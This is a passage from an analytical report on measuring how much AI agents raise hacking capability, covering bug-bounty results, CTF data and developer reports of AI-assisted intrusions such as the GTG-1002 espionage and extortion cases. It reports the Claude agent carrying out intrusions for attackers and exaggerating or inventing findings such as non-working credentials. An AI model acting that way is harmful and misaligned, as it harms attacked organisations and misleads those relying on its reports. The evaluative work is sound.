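Programmes had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports they had decided on. XBOW claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which doesn't fit its own table, though some reports marked "informative" described real flaws that a programme's rules excluded.

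Even so, the 49% figure measures the agent and its reviewers together. XBOW doesn't say how many findings its staff rejected before submission. If they rejected 500, the accepted findings would be 28% of 1,560 candidates, rather than 41% of about 1,060 submissions. XBOW also doesn't say how many targets the agent found nothing in, so the agent's success rate per target is unknown.

A HackerOne ranking can't fill these gaps. Under HackerOne's *Reputation* rules, an accepted report earns 7 points, an informative one earns nothing and one judged not applicable loses 5. Bounties add 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. Suppose an agent's owner submits 100 reports. Programmes accept 40, mark 40 as informative and judge 20 not applicable. Before bounties, the owner earns 180 points, while an expert whose 20 reports are all accepted earns 140.

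A high rank therefore reflects both quality and volume, with no adjustment for staff, computing costs or hours. XBOW's first place is good evidence that an agent with company support can find many real flaws, but weak evidence that it hacks better than an individual. HackerOne has since separated individual researchers from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls AI-powered collectives. HackerOne also reports that bots do best on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individuals still find most of the serious ones. It has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on a large community of researchers.

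### What maintainers receive

The people who receive vulnerability reports see failures that a vendor can leave out. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) describes how a flood of junk reports led the project to close its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. By then, AI had made it easy to produce a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist.

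The reports soon improved. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, and by April Stenberg no longer considered junk a problem, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Willison (2026) quotes him in May as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that their quality was higher than ever. Better models probably explain part of the improvement. Closing the bounty may also have driven away people hoping for easy money.

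Better reports can still be wrong about security. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, about 15% to 16% of reports led to a confirmed vulnerability, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. That rate can't be compared directly with XBOW's 49%, because curl is one heavily examined program and XBOW could choose among thousands of websites.

Maintainers can count failures, but they can't tell who or what did the work. A novice who forwards an agent's output and an expert who spent a week checking it may send equally polished reports. Curl's maintainers asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but LWN reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting it.

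### Kettle's field test of human guidance

In *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), James Kettle, research director at the web-security company PortSwigger, tested how far an autonomous system could get without an expert. The system looked for new ways to make web servers confuse one visitor's request with another's. It read 138 technical standards, generated 30,000 candidate techniques and tried them on websites whose owners permit such testing. It found roughly 700 vulnerable targets.

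The system could invent, test and exploit techniques without help. Kettle contributed most when one discovery suggested another. He investigated strange responses, changed the rules for flagging them and ran the search again. This produced evidence of a new type of flaw, which he couldn't exploit, and led to the discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability in Apache Traffic Server.

Kettle then tried to automate this process. He gave an AI model the evidence for each finding and asked it to explain the behaviour and consider wider implications. The new techniques it proposed led to only a few small findings. It also suggested broader ideas for him to review, one of which became the project's most important discovery: some servers use the same code to read incoming requests and outgoing responses, which could expose them to many other attacks. The model made this wider connection only some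 of the time, and Kettle recognised its importance and validated it. He thinks neither he nor the model would have found it alone.

This is some of the best evidence that an agent can achieve more with an expert directing it than it can alone. It doesn't measure how much more, because Kettle designed the system, guided it and judged the results. The autonomous version also couldn't rewrite its own detection rules, which Kettle had fixed in the code. He thinks a different design might have let it make more of these connections itself.

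Some of Kettle's help corrected faults in his own software. After he fixed one bug, the system confirmed many techniques that it had invented months earlier. Better models could also reduce the need for such help. When Kettle first gave models a hint about a technique that he had invented but not published, they never rediscovered it. With a newer model, the same approach succeeded 30% of the time.

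A novice might not contribute what Kettle did. Some of the system's early suggestions were old techniques obscure enough to look original to a newcomer. Kettle could reject them because he had studied this kind of attack for four years.

PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) concludes that an expert can be a "massive amplifier" for an AI research system. PortSwigger sells security tools to such experts, and *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) links Kettle's work to the company's AI testing product. A fairer test would give the same 50 unexplained findings to several experts, several novices and an AI model, with equal time for each. Judges who didn't know the source of each lead could then count how many proved correct.

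### Are human-only teams still unaided?

All comparisons with human-only teams assume that those teams didn't use AI. Six years of picoCTF data from CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, make this assumption doubtful. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a sudden change in 2026.

| picoCTF results | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% | 81% | 100% |
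| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Teams ranked 6th to 50th that finished within a day | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes. Across all teams, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%.

Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most likely cause, although the platform can't detect which tools people use. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the fast solves began as soon as the competition opened. The organisers also judge that the challenges were no easier, but they have no separate measure of difficulty.

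The argument that the entrants weren't simply more talented is weaker. Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning participants improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% after 2023. But a percentile rank measures people against each other, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's rank changes. The size and speed of the change are better evidence that AI caused it. So are the messages from participants whose agents had found fake flags online and submitted them unchecked.

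We can't tell from these data how many teams would secretly use AI in an event labelled human-only. Rules alone probably won't prevent it. LakeCTF bans language models, but its organisers write in *The no-LLM policy* that they won't enforce the ban. UMassCTF's organisers created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 after noticing that some teams used agents reluctantly, to keep up.

Hidden AI use makes measured uplift too small. Suppose unaided teams solve 10% of challenges and teams with AI solve 30%. If a quarter of the supposedly unaided teams use AI and also solve 30%, the average for the supposedly unaided group rises to 15%. Measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the ratio of the two groups' solve rates falls from 3 to 2.

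Secret AI use by human-only teams is likely to distort results most near the top of a ranking. If 100 of 1,000 human-only teams secretly use AI, they could take most of the top 50 places, and a comparison of elite teams would then mostly be between AI teams and other teams using AI. This could explain why the AI teams' lead in NeuroGrid shrank toward the top of the ranking, although there is no direct evidence that secret AI use was the cause.

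Results from before 2023 avoid most of this problem, but models may have learned the published solutions to those challenges. Using new challenges in a supervised room reduces both problems. The university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* took place on site, with challenges written for the event. A similar event could measure uplift if organisers provided the computers and randomly assigned which teams could use AI.

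### A checklist for competition and bounty evidence

A result can be good evidence of what an agent and its support team achieved without being an estimate of uplift. These checks help tell the two apart.

1. **Assignment.** Find out whether the organisers assigned AI at random or people chose for themselves.
2. **Human work.** Look for set-up hours, messages during the run and review afterwards. "Autonomous" may describe only the middle stage.
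3. **Unaided people.** Check what prevented the comparison group from using AI. A rule without supervision is weak protection.
4. **Tasks.** Check whether the tasks were new, who chose them and whether the best entrants solved nearly all of them.
5. **Denominator.** Establish whether a percentage covers everyone who registered, everyone who tried or only those who solved something.
6. **Calculation.** Ask for the two success rates behind any ratio, and for the final result behind any rank taken partway through.
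7. **Failures.** Look for unsuccessful runs, findings that reviewers rejected and targets where the agent found nothing.
8. **Resources.** Compare team sizes, working hours, numbers of agents and spending.
9. **Judging.** Prefer a recovered flag or a confirmed flaw to the entrant's own assessment, and note who profits from the conclusion.

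## What reports of real intrusions can show

Unlike people who enter hacking competitions or hunt for bug bounties, criminals and spies attack without permission. Researchers can't recruit them for a trial, so evidence of how they direct agents comes mainly from the companies and government agencies that investigate them. Investigators can see real targets and motives, and an AI developer can also see what an attacker asked its model to do. But none of them can see what the same attacker would have achieved without AI.

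### Who decided and who acted in two 2025 cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

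| | Extortion case | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | The operator set priorities, and Claude searched for openings | The operators |
| Who planned the attack | Claude and the operator, who also wrote standing instructions | Claude, inside a framework that the operators had built |
| Who carried it out | Mostly Claude | Claude |
| Who approved the steps | Anthropic describes no fixed gates | The operators, at a few gates |
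| Who valued the stolen data | Claude, which also worked out ransom amounts | Claude, before the operators decided what to keep |

GTG-1002's operators approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's shorter summary estimates that they made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. This resembles approval at gates, while the extortion case looks more like free supervision.

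Anthropic's descriptions of the extortion case differ, however. In August, the company emphasised that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, went further in an interview that OODA Loop quotes, describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". In its November report, Anthropic contrasted the case with GTG-1002 and stressed that people were still directing the extortion operation. These accounts are compatible if the operator set goals and Claude worked out how to reach them, but outsiders can't place the case on a supervision scale with much confidence.

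The results of the two cases aren't comparable either. The extortionist's 17 is the number of organisations affected, while GTG-1002's 30 is the number targeted. The extortionist also exploited whatever weaknesses the scans found, whereas GTG-1002 went after chosen organisations that were probably better defended. GTG-1002's lower number of break-ins is therefore not evidence that approval at gates works worse than constant direction.

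We also can't tell how much human operators contributed just from knowing that an agent needed their approval. Anthropic doesn't report how often GTG-1002's operators refused a request. If they approved everything, the same attacks would have succeeded with a script approving each request. But their judgement may explain why any of the attacks succeeded if they regularly turned down bad plans.

### Where the 80 to 90% figure comes from

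Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of requests, but it hasn't published the calculation.

The figure has also changed meaning. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic applies it to tactical operations in its full report and to the whole campaign on its website. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave Congress two more versions in December 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records him applying the figure to work that previously required humans, and in his written statement he applied it to the campaign's tasks. These shares could differ a lot because a single task can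 involve many attempts, such as testing 1,000 passwords.

Anthropic's report includes two examples with working times, from which we can calculate the operator's share of the combined time.

| Stage | Agent's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

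Pairing the shortest review with the longest run gives the operator's lowest share, 2 ÷ (2 + 240), or 0.8%. Pairing the longest review with the shortest run gives the highest, 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or 14%. If long reviews go with long runs, the share is about 3% to 5%.

Those figures are mostly below the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The difference may be because the examples leave out some human work, such as choosing targets and building the framework. If the group spent 200 hours building the framework and used it on 30 targets, that would add almost seven hours of human work per target, more than the agent's working time in either example. Clock time is also a poor measure of an agent's effort, because an agent can spend an hour waiting for a slow scan or run several sub-agents at once.

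Uplift depends on what the group would have achieved without AI, so neither the share of time nor the share of effort measures it. Suppose GTG-1002 broke into four organisations and AI did 85% of the work. Uplift in break-ins is zero if the group would have broken into the same four without AI by using more people, and four if it would have broken into none, even though AI's share of the work is 85% in both cases.

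Graham's written testimony correctly defines uplift as a comparison with working without a model. It supports the claim of uplift with the share of tasks that were automated and a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. The second estimate is more useful because it at least describes what might have replaced the AI. (If the operator and the ten team members each did an equal share of the work, the team would do 91% of it, just above the top of Anthropic's range for the automated share.) But a state-sponsored group may well have ten hackers available. If so, Claude saved it labour or freed its staff for other targets, rather than making the campaign possible.

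### The agent's false claims

Claude often exaggerated its findings during the GTG-1002 campaign and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking an agent's findings could take up much of an operator's time. Suppose an agent works for four hours and the operator spends ten minutes reviewing its summary, which is 4% of the combined time. If the operator also verifies the summary's 20 findings at five minutes each, the operator's time rises to 110 minutes, or 31% of the total. Anthropic's examples show operators reviewing findings and approving the next step, but don't give a separate time for checking whether the findings were true.

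This work may be shrinking. By September 2026, Anthropic had found an attacker whose system automatically re-tested the access it reported. Testing whether a password works is easy to automate, but judging whether a stolen document is secret or valuable is harder, and an operator who knows the target may do it much better than one who doesn't.

### What the critics disputed

Security investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that help other organisations discover whether the same attacker has reached them. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report included none. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a security specialist known as djnn who objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of detail. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical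 information and got no answer, according to its account in the AI Incident Database.

Anthropic has since addressed some of these objections. The day after publication, it corrected its summary, replacing "thousands of requests per second" with thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Graham told Congress that the company had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners. Anthropic's September 2026 report on other attackers includes indicators. Outsiders still cannot check the 80% to 90% estimate, because they would need the logs or at least a detailed account of how Anthropic counted.

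MITRE, an American research organisation, also has an entry on GTG-1002 in its catalogue of attack techniques. The entry summarises Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and an account of a powerful Claude may impress customers. But admitting that spies used its product is also embarrassing. Its incentives justify asking for better evidence, but they don't show whether the account is accurate.

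The most important criticism for uplift is about what the AI-assisted operation should be compared with. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation a hybrid of human direction and automation, and thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI, adds that state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. If ordinary scripts would have handled 60% of the tasks and Claude raised this to 85%, AI would have cut the human share from 40% to 15%, which is a large saving but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

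Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees that the attacks were simple, but thinks critics who focus on that miss the novelty of an AI coordinating them. A trial could test his view against Mitrokotsa's by giving the arm without AI the scripts and attack frameworks that a competent group would already have.

### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much AI helps attackers across many cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the person was, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact.

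Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to still count cases where one part was zero. Suppose a beginner with no bad intentions gets an agent to produce a dangerous attack tool, and the three parts score 0, 0.9 and 0.9 out of 1. Multiplying them gives zero, while adding them with equal weights gives 60 out of 100, which is enough to get an investigator's attention.

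The score is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it doesn't measure uplift. A capable spy who gets modest help from Claude could outscore a novice who gets a lot, because two of the score's three parts can be high without much help from the model. Guru and colleagues also say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The most relevant finding in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. Removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide to risk, and it varied little with skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16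 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

Skill can affect success substantially even when the correlation between them is weak. In the invented trial, experts directing the agent succeed 85% of the time and novices 70%. With equal numbers of each, the correlation between expertise and success would be only about 0.18, even though experts fail half as often. Anthropic's investigators also had to judge skill largely from activity in which Claude was helping, and errors in those judgements would weaken the correlation further.

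The tasks attackers used Claude for were a better guide to their risk scores. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may account for some of this gap if it rates such activity as especially risky. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its high score to the software the group had built to chain the steps together.

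The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. AI may have made attackers more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which may differ from the rest.

### Judging uplift by speed, scale and depth

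In September 2026, Anthropic tried to judge uplift by attackers' speed, scale and depth. This is better than counting the agent's share of the work, but each result still needs a baseline for comparison.

| Dimension | Example from Anthropic | What a comparison would need |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An attacker went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | The same attacker's usual time without AI |
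| Scale | One hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 | The number one person could manage with ordinary tools |
| Depth | The same hacktivist built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of personal data | How far the hacktivist would have got alone |

In place of data for the last column, Anthropic offers its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That judgement is plausible, since they have seen many attacks, but they state no margin of error. The hacktivist case is still unusually informative because the numbers of targets and successes are both reported, giving a success rate of at least one in three.

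The September cases also show why autonomy is a poor proxy for uplift. Some operations ran for hours or days with little human input, yet several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. One group used several levels of supervision at once, so no single level describes all of its attacks. Its automated workflows looked for targets around the world, while its members reserved hands-on work for victims inside China.

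### What Amazon and the NCSC saw

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 network-security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's own files on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used AI models from at least two companies, so no single company's logs would have contained the whole operation.

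The files recorded failures as well as successes. AWS rates the attacker's technical skill as low to medium and describes the operation as broad but shallow. AI supplied accurate commands and detailed plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim instead. Someone directing a more capable agent might have got further, since agents can read an error and try something else. This case is therefore closer to the chat arm, although AI also wrote many of the tools.

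AWS thinks operating at this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. However, part of the success had little to do with AI, because the attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, which ordinary scripts can also find and try. AI may have helped more with organising the stolen information and planning what to do inside each network, where the attacker had less success. On Anthropic's three dimensions, the case suggests a large gain in scale and a small gain in depth.

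Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) receives reports from many victims, whichever AI model the attacker used. According to Martin, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 and linked it partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of AI access. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company, so developers' reports could miss a growing share of AI-assisted attacks.

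AI-assisted attacks can rise with little or no rise in total attacks. Suppose a country has 100 attacks a month, ten of them using AI, and later has 110, of which 40 use AI. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the total has risen by only 10%, because most of the new AI users were already attacking. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported earlier in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The agency agrees with Anthropic about speed and scale, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to Claude.

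### Which attackers investigators miss

Investigators can only describe the attackers they catch. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts use an AI model to attack companies, and its developer catches 50 of the novices but only 10 of the experts, because novices are worse at hiding. Novices would make up 83% of the known cases, although they are half of the attackers, and a reader might wrongly conclude that AI mainly helps novices.

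Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Such a collection can show that one person with an agent can attack many organisations in a month, but it can't show how often people try and fail.

Catching an attacker can also reduce the number of successful break-ins. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack and banned its accounts over the following ten days. Some of the unsuccessful intrusions might have succeeded with more time, so the handful of break-ins may understate what the group and its agent could do.

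### Making trials more like real intrusions

The two 2025 cases suggest two supervision levels to compare. In one arm, operators would direct the agent freely, as the extortionist did. In the other, the agent would stop only at GTG-1002's three kinds of gate, where operators would make about five decisions per target. For this arm, researchers would have to drop the pause every 30 minutes from the earlier gate protocol, which would leave some stuck agents without help.

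The extortionist's standing instructions covered preferred methods and which victims to prioritise, so the records in both arms should include anything operators prepare beforehand.

Trials also need tasks in which the agent can make errors it does not detect. A test network could contain expired passwords and documents that look confidential but are already public. Operators would submit only what they believed to be real and lose points for false claims, and the trial would record how long they spent checking. The autonomous arm should include an automatic checker, or the operators will get credit for work that a simple script could do.

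Giving operators several targets at once would also make the approval gates more realistic. With 30 targets and five decisions each, operators face 150 decisions. At ten minutes each, the review would take 25 hours, and people with that much to approve may start skimming. A trial with one target and a rested operator would probably overestimate how carefully attackers supervise their agents.

Some of the targets in a trial should be easy, and operators should be free to abandon the hard ones, as the attacker in Amazon's report did. A trial that assigned everyone one hard target could show no uplift, even if agents let people break into many more easy targets in a day.
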